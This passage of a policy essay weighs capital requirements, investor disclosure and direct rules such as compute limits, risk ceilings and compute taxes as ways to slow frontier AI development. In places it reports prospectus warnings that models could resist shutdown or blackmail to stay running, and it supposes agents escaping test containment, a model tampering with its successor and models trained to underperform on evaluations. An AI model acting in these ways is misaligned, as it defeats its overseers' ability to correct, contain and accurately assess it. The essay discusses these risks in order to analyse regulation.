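(project's surplus + deposit insurance subsidy) / capital the loan uses

The surplus is what the project earns beyond its cost. The subsidy exists because insured depositors do not demand higher interest from a riskier bank, so the bank's shareholders keep the gains on its loans while the public pays part of the losses.

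This example uses invented numbers, replaces polluters with AI companies, and leaves out the subsidy. Banks have $1.2 billion of capital. There are 40 AI projects and 100 ordinary ones, and each needs a $100 million loan. An AI project has a surplus of $3 million, and an ordinary one $1.8 million. An ordinary loan always uses $12 million of capital, so the bank can earn at most 15 percent on that capital.

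| Risk weight on AI loans | Capital per AI loan | Most an AI loan can earn | AI loans made | Ordinary loans made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12m | 25% | 40 | 60 |
| 150% | $18m | 16.7% | 40 | 40 |
| 200% | $24m | 12.5% | 0 | 100 |

At a risk weight of 150 percent, AI loans are still the best use of a bank's capital. Banks make all 40 of them, but each now uses more capital, so 20 ordinary businesses lose their loans. Above about 167 percent, ordinary loans become more attractive, so at 200 percent the AI projects get no loans.

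Oehmke and Opp call the less attractive type of borrower, which gets whatever capital is left, the marginal borrower. A small increase in the capital requirement for any type of loan reduces lending only to these borrowers. If AI projects were marginal, even a small surcharge would cut lending to them. So a supervisor who wanted to slow AI would have to know how banks ranked AI loans and whether the surcharge was big enough to change that ranking.

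Profitable AI projects are probably near the top of the ranking, while heavily indebted data-centre companies may be near the margin. Oehmke and Opp also simulated an economy with 10,000 clean and 10,000 polluting companies of varying profitability, in which banks could raise new capital at a cost. When the requirement on polluters rose from 15 to 20 percent, 1,253 companies lost their loans, including 410 clean ones.

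The result also depends on how much capital banks have. In the example, if banks had $2.2 billion, they could make all 140 loans even at a 200 percent weight. Oehmke and Opp conclude that capital requirements are a poor substitute for a carbon tax, especially in advanced economies, where banks have plenty of capital and companies can easily borrow elsewhere. The large American AI companies operate in such an economy.

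### The conflict with bank safety

If AI projects are much more profitable, with a surplus of $20 million each, banks still lend to AI first even when the supervisor makes them fund AI loans entirely with capital. Each AI loan can still earn 20 percent, while ordinary loans can earn only 15 percent.

The supervisor can make banks prefer ordinary loans to AI projects only by lowering the requirement on ordinary loans. At 9 percent, an ordinary loan uses $9 million of capital and can earn 20 percent on it. Banks prefer the loan once the requirement falls just below 9 percent. This cuts the protection against losses on every ordinary loan by at least a quarter in order to slow an unrelated industry. The 100 ordinary loans would also use only about $900 million of the banks' capital, which leaves about $300 million, enough for three AI projects.

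Oehmke and Opp show that as banks accumulate capital, sacrificing bank safety to reduce pollution eventually stops being worthwhile. A regulator that cares about both then does best to set capital requirements for safety alone.

Whether leakage is a problem also depends on which of these goals the regulator has. If an AI company replaces its bank loan with a bond, the risk leaves the banks, which should please a supervisor concerned about bank failures. But the company still has its funding, so the rule has failed if the aim was to slow AI.

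A second instrument removes the conflict. Oehmke and Opp, who cite Tinbergen, show that if an environmental regulator sets the right carbon tax, a bank regulator can ignore pollution and still set the best capital requirements. By the same reasoning, if a direct AI rule addressed capability risk, bank supervisors could focus only on the risk of losses.

Capital requirements could help in one indirect way. Suppose banks had lent heavily to data centres, many of which would be left empty by a strict limit on AI training. A government might then abandon the limit for fear of a banking crisis. In Oehmke and Opp's model, banks foresee this and keep lending to polluters, which makes the government even less likely to act. A high enough capital requirement on those loans prevents this, because the banks could absorb the losses. For AI, this would help only to the extent that the government was worried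 about banks. Much of the money comes from shareholders and bondholders, so a government might be more afraid of a stock-market crash.

### What supervisors are worried about

In 2025 and 2026, supervisors worried about AI lending because it could cause losses to lenders. In remarks the Federal Reserve published in May 2026, Governor Michelle Bowman said that recent bankruptcies had raised concerns about the quality of private credit loans, and that worries about loans to industries AI might disrupt, such as software, had added to those concerns. She also said that bank lending to nonbank financial firms had grown faster over the past decade than any other category of bank loan.

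Those remarks concerned companies that AI might put out of business, not the companies building it. A supervisor who acted on them might raise the risk weight on loans to software firms. This would not slow AI developers and, by the logic of Oehmke and Opp's model, could even free bank capital for lending to them.

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS looked at the AI builders themselves and worried that excessive optimism could lead to overinvestment and weaker credit quality. Gomes added that expensive computing equipment could become obsolete sooner than lenders expect. He argued that financial stability should sometimes take precedence over inflation and employment. Cornelia Holthausen at the ECB also warned about financial stability.

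No supervisor appears to have raised the risk weight on AI loans for any reason. The American agencies loosened limits on risky lending when they withdrew the leveraged-loan guidance. According to White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, Bowman has also observed that when bank rules become too burdensome for the risk involved, banks stop offering a service and nonbanks take it over.

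Supervisors could still raise the weight on AI loans if those loans became riskier. Chips lose value quickly, so they are poor security for a long loan. But the example above shows that a higher weight might make banks safer without slowing AI. Oehmke and Opp similarly find that when polluters become riskier, a regulator concerned only with bank safety should always raise the requirement on loans to them, even if only clean borrowers lose loans as a result.

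### A risk weight linked to safety

A better rule would make the risk weight depend on the borrower's safety record. For example, banks could lend at the 100 percent weight to a developer that devoted 25 percent of its compute to safety research, and at 150 percent to one that did not. No bank supervisor seems to have proposed this. Such a rule would at least target the share of compute devoted to safety, which a uniform surcharge or a higher interest rate would not directly change. In Tinbergen's terms, it would be an instrument independent of the interest rate.

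The incentive would be small, though. Suppose a developer owes banks $10 billion and spends $20 billion a year on compute, 5 percent of it on safety research. The lower risk weight would save it 0.48 percent of $10 billion, or $48 million a year. Raising its safety share to 25 percent would mean moving $4 billion of compute from other work. Even if banks had to fund loans to careless developers entirely with capital, the saving would be only about $700 million. Careless developers could also avoid the penalty by selling bonds.

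The rule might justify cheaper precautions. If tighter containment of test systems cost $20 million a year, a saving of $48 million would justify it. Tighter containment could be valuable, since weak containment was one of the immediate causes of the July attack on Hugging Face.

Errors in judging safety would weaken the incentive further. Suppose careful developers have an 80 percent chance of qualifying for the lower weight, and careless ones a 30 percent chance. Being careful then raises the chance of getting the $48 million by 50 percentage points, so it is worth $24 million on average.

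Oehmke and Opp point out another problem with lower capital requirements for favoured borrowers. If the regulator cannot tell financially safe borrowers from risky ones within the favoured group, the discount is worth most on loans to the riskiest. An AI developer could have an excellent safety record and be close to bankruptcy. A risk weight of 150 percent might be right for its credit risk and 100 percent for its safety record, but a loan can have only one weight. The supervisor could avoid weakening banks by only adding safety penalties to the normal weight, but banks would then hold more capital than the credit risk required, which could reduce lending to other businesses.

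OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so the bank's borrower is often a cloud company or a special-purpose vehicle that has no AI models of its own. The supervisor would have to base the risk weight on the developers who use the data center, and revise it when the tenants change.

To set the weight, somebody would have to define safety research, check how developers used their compute, test their models and investigate incidents. Bank supervisors are experts in credit, so they would need new staff or an outside agency to do this. A direct AI regulator would need to do the same work, but could then require the 25 percent safety share from every developer, including those with no bank debt.

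## Disclosure to investors

Before a supervisor could tie risk weights to safety, somebody would have to find out how developers use their compute and what goes wrong in their tests. Disclosure rules could make developers publish some of this. In 2010 the US Congress used such rules to try to make American mines safer and to cut off money to armed groups in eastern Congo, aims that had little to do with protecting investors. The mines became somewhat safer, but the violence in Congo seems to have got worse.

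### From a published fact to a safer company

Disclosure changes a company's behaviour through the reactions of the people who read it. When a company publishes a fact that it would rather keep quiet, investors decide that its shares or bonds are worth less, and the price falls. This bothers the managers, who own shares, plan to issue new ones or worry about their jobs, so they fix the problem before the next report. Customers, employees, journalists and regulators may also read the report and put pressure on the company, even if the price never moves.

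A disclosure rule can inform investors of a fact only if the company knows the fact and the rule covers it. Securities rules mostly require companies to disclose what matters to investors, so they cover a danger to other people only as far as it could cost the company money.

Investors also have to notice what companies disclose. Companies tend to repeat the wording of their last report, and *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared successive reports by US companies from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording had lower share returns in the following months. A portfolio that bet against them and bought the companies that had changed little earned up to 1.88 percent a month. The new wording evidently contained bad news that investors took months to absorb.

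Risk sections are especially likely to contain standard text. A company that has warned of a danger is better protected if shareholders later claim it hid that danger, and it faces no penalty for warning of too much. Its lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to list whatever might go wrong, in language general enough to still be true next year.

Finally, disclosure works only if making the business safer is the cheapest way to improve the next report. If the company can relabel the problem for less, or move it somewhere the rule does not cover, the report will improve but the danger will stay the same.

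### What the share price leaves out

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose the money they invested but owe nothing beyond it. This makes little difference for most accidents, because the company can pay for the damage, but it keeps nearly all of the cost of a catastrophe out of the share price.

Suppose a developer would be worth $500 billion if nothing went wrong, but there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the company and does $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage to others is $500 billion, as much as the company would be worth without the catastrophe. The shareholders' expected loss is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion.

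The company could spend $20 billion on a safety programme that halves the chance of catastrophe.

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected damage to others | $500bn | $250bn |
| Value of the company | $495bn | $477.5bn |
| Value if shareholders had to pay for all the damage | −$5bn | $227.5bn |

The programme prevents $250 billion of expected damage for $20 billion, yet it lowers the company's value by 3.5 percent. More disclosure would not help, since the investors in this example already know everything.

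News about the danger would hardly move the price either. If investors learned that the chance was 1 percent, not the 0.1 percent they had believed, the company's value would fall from $499.5 billion to $495 billion, or 0.9 percent. Even if the developer's compute fell by the same proportion, the delay would be about a day and a half under the formula in Gan's model.

If the catastrophe killed everyone, the share price might not react at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. Selling the shares would not make an investor any safer, so even a frightened investor has no financial reason to prefer another company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expected extinction would save less, which would push up interest rates.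 Higher rates would lower the value of long-lived assets in general, not specifically the shares of the company that caused the danger.

Disclosure to investors works better for accidents that a developer can survive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a developer's agents escape from a test and damage other companies' systems, which would cost the developer $10 billion in compensation and lost customers. Its shareholders would bear all of that cost. A $300 million improvement in containment that halved the chance would be worth $500 million to them, so they should want it. Disclosure might therefore somewhat improve security and containment, which were the weak points in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

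Nobody could put a reliable figure for the 1 percent in a company report, though. An auditor can check how many people a company injured last year, but not the probability of something that has never happened. Reasonable investors could disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred.

### Mine-safety records

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about the financial crisis but included a mine safety rule in section 1503. Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and operate American mines must list serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also announce within four business days any inspector's order to clear a mine because of imminent danger.

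The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website, so the rule gave investors no information that wasn't already public. This makes it a good test of whether including information in financial reports has an effect of its own. *The real effects of mandated dissemination of non-financial information through financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not, before and after the rule. This controls for anything that affected both groups equally, such as tougher inspections after the disaster.

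Safety citations at the mines covered by the rule fell by 11 percent relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Labour productivity fell by nearly 1 percent, which suggests that managers gave up some output to work more safely. Mine operators report their own injuries, so a company could leave some out to look safer. But government inspectors write the citations, which fell by almost as much.

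Christensen and colleagues consider pressure from the stock market a possible explanation. Embarrassment may also have played a part, since executives now had to sign reports that listed deaths at their mines. The 13 percent fall in injuries was worthwhile but modest, and reducing the chance of losing control of an AI model by the same proportion would still leave most of the danger.

### Conflict minerals

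Section 1502 of the same law covers tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, which go into phones, computers and many other products. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo were taking money from the mines. The rule requires companies that file with the SEC to investigate whether these metals might come from Congo or its neighbours, and to publish what they find. Congress hoped that companies would stop buying from mines that funded the fighting.

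Many buyers stopped buying from the region because that was easier than tracing each shipment. Much of this happened before companies filed the first reports in 2014, under a detailed rule that the SEC had adopted only in 2012. The reports gave readers little information. The US Government Accountability Office found in *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) that about two thirds of companies could not determine whether their metals came from the region, and none could determine whether their purchases had financed armed groups.

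*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) used the locations of mines and violent incidents to compare areas the policy affected with areas it did not. Looting of civilians increased, and battles shifted toward gold-mining areas, where smuggling is easier and the policy had less effect. An armed group that regularly taxes a mine has some reason to protect the miners, but if the mine stops making money, the group may rob people instead.

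These effects lasted. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) used a larger set of mines and followed events through 2015. In a territory with an average number of gold mines, the policy increased battles by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent, compared with the averages before the law.

*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) used household surveys of mothers' birth histories to compare infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those in other villages, before and after the law. It estimated that infant mortality near the mines rose from 60 to 146 deaths per 1,000 births, apparently in part because families who lost mining income used less health care. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, since surveys record few deaths in any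 one group of villages. The Congolese government also suspended small-scale mining in the east for about six months from September 2010. The American law may have helped to bring about this ban, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

The mine rule and the minerals rule differed mainly in what the reporting company could control. A mining company can make its own mine safer, and inspectors will record the change. An electronics company cannot disarm a militia several suppliers away, but it can change suppliers. Current reports on catastrophic AI risk differ from those required by either rule.

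| | Mine safety | Conflict minerals | Catastrophe from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the report | Violations, penalties and deaths at the company's own mines | Possible origin of metals from many suppliers | General warnings |
| Who establishes the facts | Government inspectors | The company, by asking its suppliers | The developer |
| Cheapest way to a better report | Make the mine safer | Stop buying from the region | Change the wording |

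A developer controls its own models, as a mining company controls its mines, so an AI version of the mine rule is possible. It would have to cover facts that someone other than the developer can count.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic was the first company devoted to frontier AI to list its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. On 26 October, it published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, as *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX's prospectus had only 38 pages of risks.

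Some of the warnings are very unusual for a company selling shares. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It uses its own models to build their successors, and warns that this could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied such disclosures with an invented warning, fairly close to the real text, that the company's products might bring about the collapse of civilization.

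But investors learn little from such disclosure about how dangerous the models are. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that they are right. The press accounts of these warnings mention no probabilities. One of the more concrete disclosures is a September 2025 incident in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets and broke into a few.

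The legal purpose of the document also shapes the warnings. Anthropic says that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation and so "adversely affect our business". This describes the danger to shareholders and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety.

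Anthropic also warns investors in its filing about going too slowly. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if its models do not learn to improve themselves, and that it will not slow down alone. Gan notes that the filing also describes delayed releases and restricted access to some models while safety measures caught up. A shareholder could take either passage as a reason to complain to the managers.

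Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Its shareholders would therefore gain if other developers, such as OpenAI, became more careful, but they have no way to make that happen.

After all these warnings, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This doesn't prove that investors ignored the warnings, because the price might have been higher without them, and most investors had heard about these dangers before. A 34 percent rise in one day would easily hide the 0.9 percent fall in the earlier example.

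If the share price did fall because of safety worries, shareholders could do little about the managers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. This protects the company from shareholders who want it to hurry and from any who want it to be more careful. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and release and not to bend to business pressure. The share structure may let him keep that promise, but whether he does depends on the founders, not on disclosure.

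### What going public did for the money

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell its shares, and it received about $79.4 billion from the sale, more than four times what it spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Disclosure also tends to make capital cheaper, because investors pay more for shares when they are less worried that other traders know more than they do. *Disclosure, Liquidity, and the Cost of Capital* (Diamond and Verrecchia, 1991) sets out this argument. A stricter disclosure rule could therefore speed up AI development a little, at least for a developer with good results to report.

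The accounts also suggest that a fall in Anthropic's share price would take a long time to affect its compute. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the proceeds of the sale bring this to about $211 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, so the money would cover roughly two years of these deals even without any revenue. Most of the cloud agreements also cannot be cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

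### Where the compute goes

The most useful part of the filing for AI policy is its account of spending on compute. Gan calculates from it that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. In 2025 the share was at least 62 percent. The table gives the breakdown from Tom's Hardware, which estimated the last two rows.

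| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 100% |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | 27% |
| Free access, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | 66% |

Gan uses these accounts to ask who should give up compute if a regulator wanted more of it for safety. In his model, the compute should come from capability research rather than customers when that research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. He concludes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest taking it from capability research.

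The conclusion is fragile. Removing free users lowers the 73 percent to about 66 percent. Removing safety research as well, which is roughly 6 percent of research compute, leaves about 62 percent of the total for capability research and internal use together, just below Gan's threshold. The true share could be higher, because free access may have cost less than the maximum in the table, or lower, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute it uses internally. Gan acknowledges that the true share could fall below the threshold.

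Anthropic says that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so its accounts do not separate safety research from other workloads. They therefore lack the number that a safety rule would need most. The 6 percent estimate comes from a separate post in September and, as Gan notes, rests on best-effort labels for a single week. It may be about right, but a regulator could hardly use it to enforce a 25 percent minimum.

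Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Anthropic's compute expense was $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined, according to the research firm Sacra. But $5 billion of that was for short-term compute at higher prices, so the number of chips probably rose less than spending did.

Some figures were missing for other reasons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the October filing left the total of Anthropic's long-term compute commitments blank. Outside estimates ranged from at least $518 billion to as much as $807 billion, partly because they counted different things. Gomes asked where the debts behind the AI boom would end up, and the public still could not tell for Anthropic, one of the boom's biggest customers.

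Investors know even less about other developers. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them. The accounts record revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Google and Meta publish full accounts, but these cover whole groups in which frontier AI is one business among many.

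### Measurements for other instruments

An AI rule modelled on section 1503 would require companies to report a few numbers instead of more warnings. Each quarterly report could include a table of compute by use, with a separate line for safety research, and the number of times models escaped their test systems. Companies would have to announce a serious escape within four business days.

The developer would still have most of the information. Mine inspectors can write citations without the company's consent, but AI developers usually discover escapes through their own tests. If each escape they found cost them money, some would test less. A developer could also label capability research as safety research. The two are hard to tell apart because work that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Outside evaluators working inside the company could do the inspector's job.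 Anthropic has committed to accept such evaluators, though they would need access to its compute records as well as its models.

Accurate disclosures would make the other instruments work better. Quarterly compute figures from several developers would let economists estimate how AI investment responds to interest rates. A bank supervisor could use the line item for safety to set a risk weight. The AI regulator would gain the most, because it could see how much a limit on capability research had slowed each developer and adjust the limit.

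The example based on Brainard's argument illustrates the size of this gain. In that example, adding a blunt tool to a direct limit reduced the expected squared miss from 28.8 to 24. If better measurement cut the typical error in the limit's effect from 2 months to 1, the limit alone would reduce the expected squared miss to about 8.5. Halving the error is optimistic, since some of the uncertainty is about how research will go. But even cutting it to 1.75 months would reduce the expected squared miss to about 23, which is lower than with the blunt tool.

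OpenAI could avoid publishing these numbers by staying private, whereas transparency duties in AI law can apply to a developer whoever owns it.

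## Rules aimed directly at AI, and how far they lag

A direct AI rule applies to a developer whether its money comes from a bank, a bond issue or advertising. It therefore avoids the leakage that weakens a capital requirement, although work can still move abroad. The main types of rule differ greatly in which target they affect and by how much. As of early December 2026, no rule that would control the pace of frontier AI development appeared to be in force anywhere.

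### Compute thresholds

Most lawmakers have distinguished frontier developers from the many firms that make smaller models by the number of operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law starts at 10²⁶. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the same threshold for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives.

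A threshold only determines which developers have duties. Depending on the duties, it can improve security and release conditions, but it doesn't limit the pace of development because developers may cross it whenever they like. It also has almost no side effects on the rest of the economy.

Its weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. An older report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations. If better methods alone halved the operations needed each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. A new developer could then build an equally capable model and have no duties under California's law. The state could keep lowering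 the threshold, but the law would then cover more firms every year.

A regulator could measure capability itself. The AI Futures Project suggests using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. A developer might train its models to do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this.

### Limits on research compute

Limits on how developers use their compute directly affect the pace of AI development. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent to do safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario.

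With Gan's formula, cutting capability research to 10 percent of compute would extend the takeoff period from 18 months to 33, a delay of 15 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capability, as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which reduces the delay to about 10 months. A one-point rise in interest rates gave a delay of less than six days. Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 52 percent if every developer cuts capability research to 10 percent of compute, and to 40 percent if they all cut it to 5 percent. Neither figure includes the effect of the extra safety research.

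The two minimums are also independent instruments. Raising the customers' minimum slows capability without changing the safety share, while raising the safety minimum changes both. A government could therefore choose the pace of capability and the safety share separately, which it cannot do with policies that work through the cost of capital.

Customers would get more use of existing models and wait longer for better ones. The earlier invented example assumed that a direct limit has no effect on inflation, which is too simple. Developers with little research to run would probably order fewer chips, and AI spending has been supporting both investment and share prices. But the central bank could respond with its own instrument, as it would to any other fall in demand.

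Enforcement would be harder, because a developer could give a friendly outside company access to its model, have the company generate training data with it, and buy the data. The AI Futures Project proposes banning developers from buying such data or training on customers' conversations, and placing auditors inside AI companies to check compliance.

Auditors would also struggle to separate safety research from capability research, so the proposal requires publication. A developer that did capability research on its safety compute would pay the full cost and share the results with its rivals. But developers might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would start with a 5 percent minimum and raise it once the arrangement worked.

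A fixed share gains most of the extra time early on, when models are weaker and the time is less useful. Another option in the proposal would slow the later stages more by letting developers use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that capabilities would build up under this rule without feedback on how the models behave in use, and that nobody could say exactly when training ends.

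Foreign developers limit what these measures can achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. An American limit could therefore gain roughly the 12 months in the earlier example, and little more without an agreement with China. The group adds that slower American progress would slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models and could steal less.

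Gan also finds that requiring every developer to publish its capability findings immediately would slow the race in theory, because nobody could gain a lead by hurrying. In practice, publication would be late and incomplete, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### Risk ceilings and outside evaluators

The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule in principle would limit risk directly. Developers would make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that their work is safe enough. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates.

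The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling of about 1 percent a month on the probability of catastrophe from each of three companies. If all three stayed at the ceiling for 17 months, the total probability would be 40 percent. The group admits that this is enormously high, but it estimates 75 percent at full speed.

With a ceiling on estimated risk, the developer can choose the cheapest way to reduce danger. If it caught a model trying to tamper with its successor, it could withdraw that model without slowing its other work. The government would not need separate instruments for pace, the safety share and containment, because all three would count toward one estimate of risk.

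That estimate is the weak point. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 1 and 3 percent, the average is 1.4 percent and the company must cut back, even though two of the three think it is within the limit. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even an AI's ability to help make biological weapons. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

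Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers. A government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a uniform compute limit. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and report on it, do not move any of the four targets by themselves, but they make other rules enforceable and may make voluntary restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals find it harder to hold back when each can hide its internal progress, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before the other notices. Evaluators who reported internal capabilities would let rivals notice sooner.

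Access is still voluntary, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Another reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings don't affect it, then narrow access when they would constrain its training.

### Taxes on compute

Of the rules aimed directly at AI, a tax on compute is the most like a financial tool. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to make companies pay for the harm they cause, to compensate those who bear it, and to fund oversight. Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes. But Faivre and Cen call taxation "a blunt instrument" and want it to supplement other rules.

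In the earlier example, a tax of $3 a year on $100 of chips would raise their yearly cost of $30 by 10 percent. If compute fell in inverse proportion, by about 9 percent, the delay would be about 16 days under Gan's formula. A 12-month delay would require a tax of about $165 a year on the same chips.

Home buyers would not pay the tax, so it is independent of the interest rate. But like a higher cost of capital, it would also make safety research more expensive, so whether it made AI safer would depend on the uncertain condition that Jensen and colleagues found. A tax on capability research alone would avoid this problem, but tax inspectors would need the same information as the auditors of a compute limit.

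Faivre and Cen warn that companies could also avoid the tax by moving computing to places with lower taxes, and that inspectors would have trouble deciding what counts as AI. Their example is the electricity used to produce search results that may later become training data.

A small tax could still pay for better measurement. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, so a 1 percent tax would have raised about $188 million from that company alone. The tax would have caused a delay of less than two days, but the money could have paid for many evaluators.

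### Prices and limits

If a regulator knew exactly how developers would respond, it could reach the same result with a tax or a limit. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two when regulators cannot predict the response. A regulator that sets a tax may misjudge the resulting quantity, and one that sets a limit may misjudge the cost of meeting it. The better choice depends on which mistake does more damage.

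Suppose the regulator expects a developer to gain 100 − q from the qth unit of research compute, but the true gain is equally likely to be 20 higher or 20 lower. At 50 units, one more unit does harm worth 50, so the regulator can set either a tax of 50 per unit or a limit of 50 units. With the tax, the developer uses 70 units if its gains are high and 30 if they are low. With the limit, it uses 50 in both cases.

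| Harm from each further unit | Best amount | Average loss with the tax | Average loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 | 30 or 70 units | 0 | 200 |
| Rises by 1 per unit | 40 or 60 units | 100 | 100 |
| Rises by 4 per unit | 46 or 54 units | 640 | 40 |

The loss is the value given up by missing the best amount. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the tax is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error (400 here), c is how fast the developer's gain falls with each unit (1 here), and b is how fast the harm rises. When harm rises faster than the gain falls, the limit is better.

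A limit therefore suits a danger that rises sharply past some level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger is zero below the safety threshold and can jump once developers cross it. A tax that let them overshoot slightly could be disastrous, while a limit set just below the threshold would be safe.

Gan's model does not have this shape. Cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe by 9 points, but cutting it from 10 to 5 percent lowers it by 12. Each unit of capability research does more harm when there is less of it, so Weitzman's argument does not support a limit there. But in the same model, the common rule that is best for the developers themselves would reduce capability research to 0.06 percent of compute. A limit that strict is practically a pause, and a tax with the same effect would be absurdly high. The case for limits on AI depends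 on where the danger lies, which nobody has measured.

### A standard in the wrong place

A safety standard can also make AI less safe if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Both companies spend money on safety and share the revenue, which rises as the final product gets safer.

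This example uses invented numbers for their simplest case. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally. The developer pays the square of the safety level it reaches, and the specialist then pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so final safety is 2.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8. The developer would earn 4 − 1 = 3 if it still added 1 unit, but 3.6 if it added nothing and left the specialist to supply all 1.8 units. It therefore adds nothing, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The specialist's profit falls from 3 to 0.36, which is just enough to keep it in business.

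Requiring 1.2 units from the developer as well prevents this. The specialist then adds its usual 1 unit, and final safety rises to 2.2. Laufer and colleagues find that setting standards for both companies can sometimes leave both better off, because each can rely on the other's effort.

Their model suits faults that customers notice and pay to avoid. It fits capability risk less well, since customers pay little to reduce the risk of harm to strangers. But it is still a reason to be cautious about rules that cover only the uses of AI and not frontier developers.

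### What was in force in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that power does not extend to how fast the company develops its next model.

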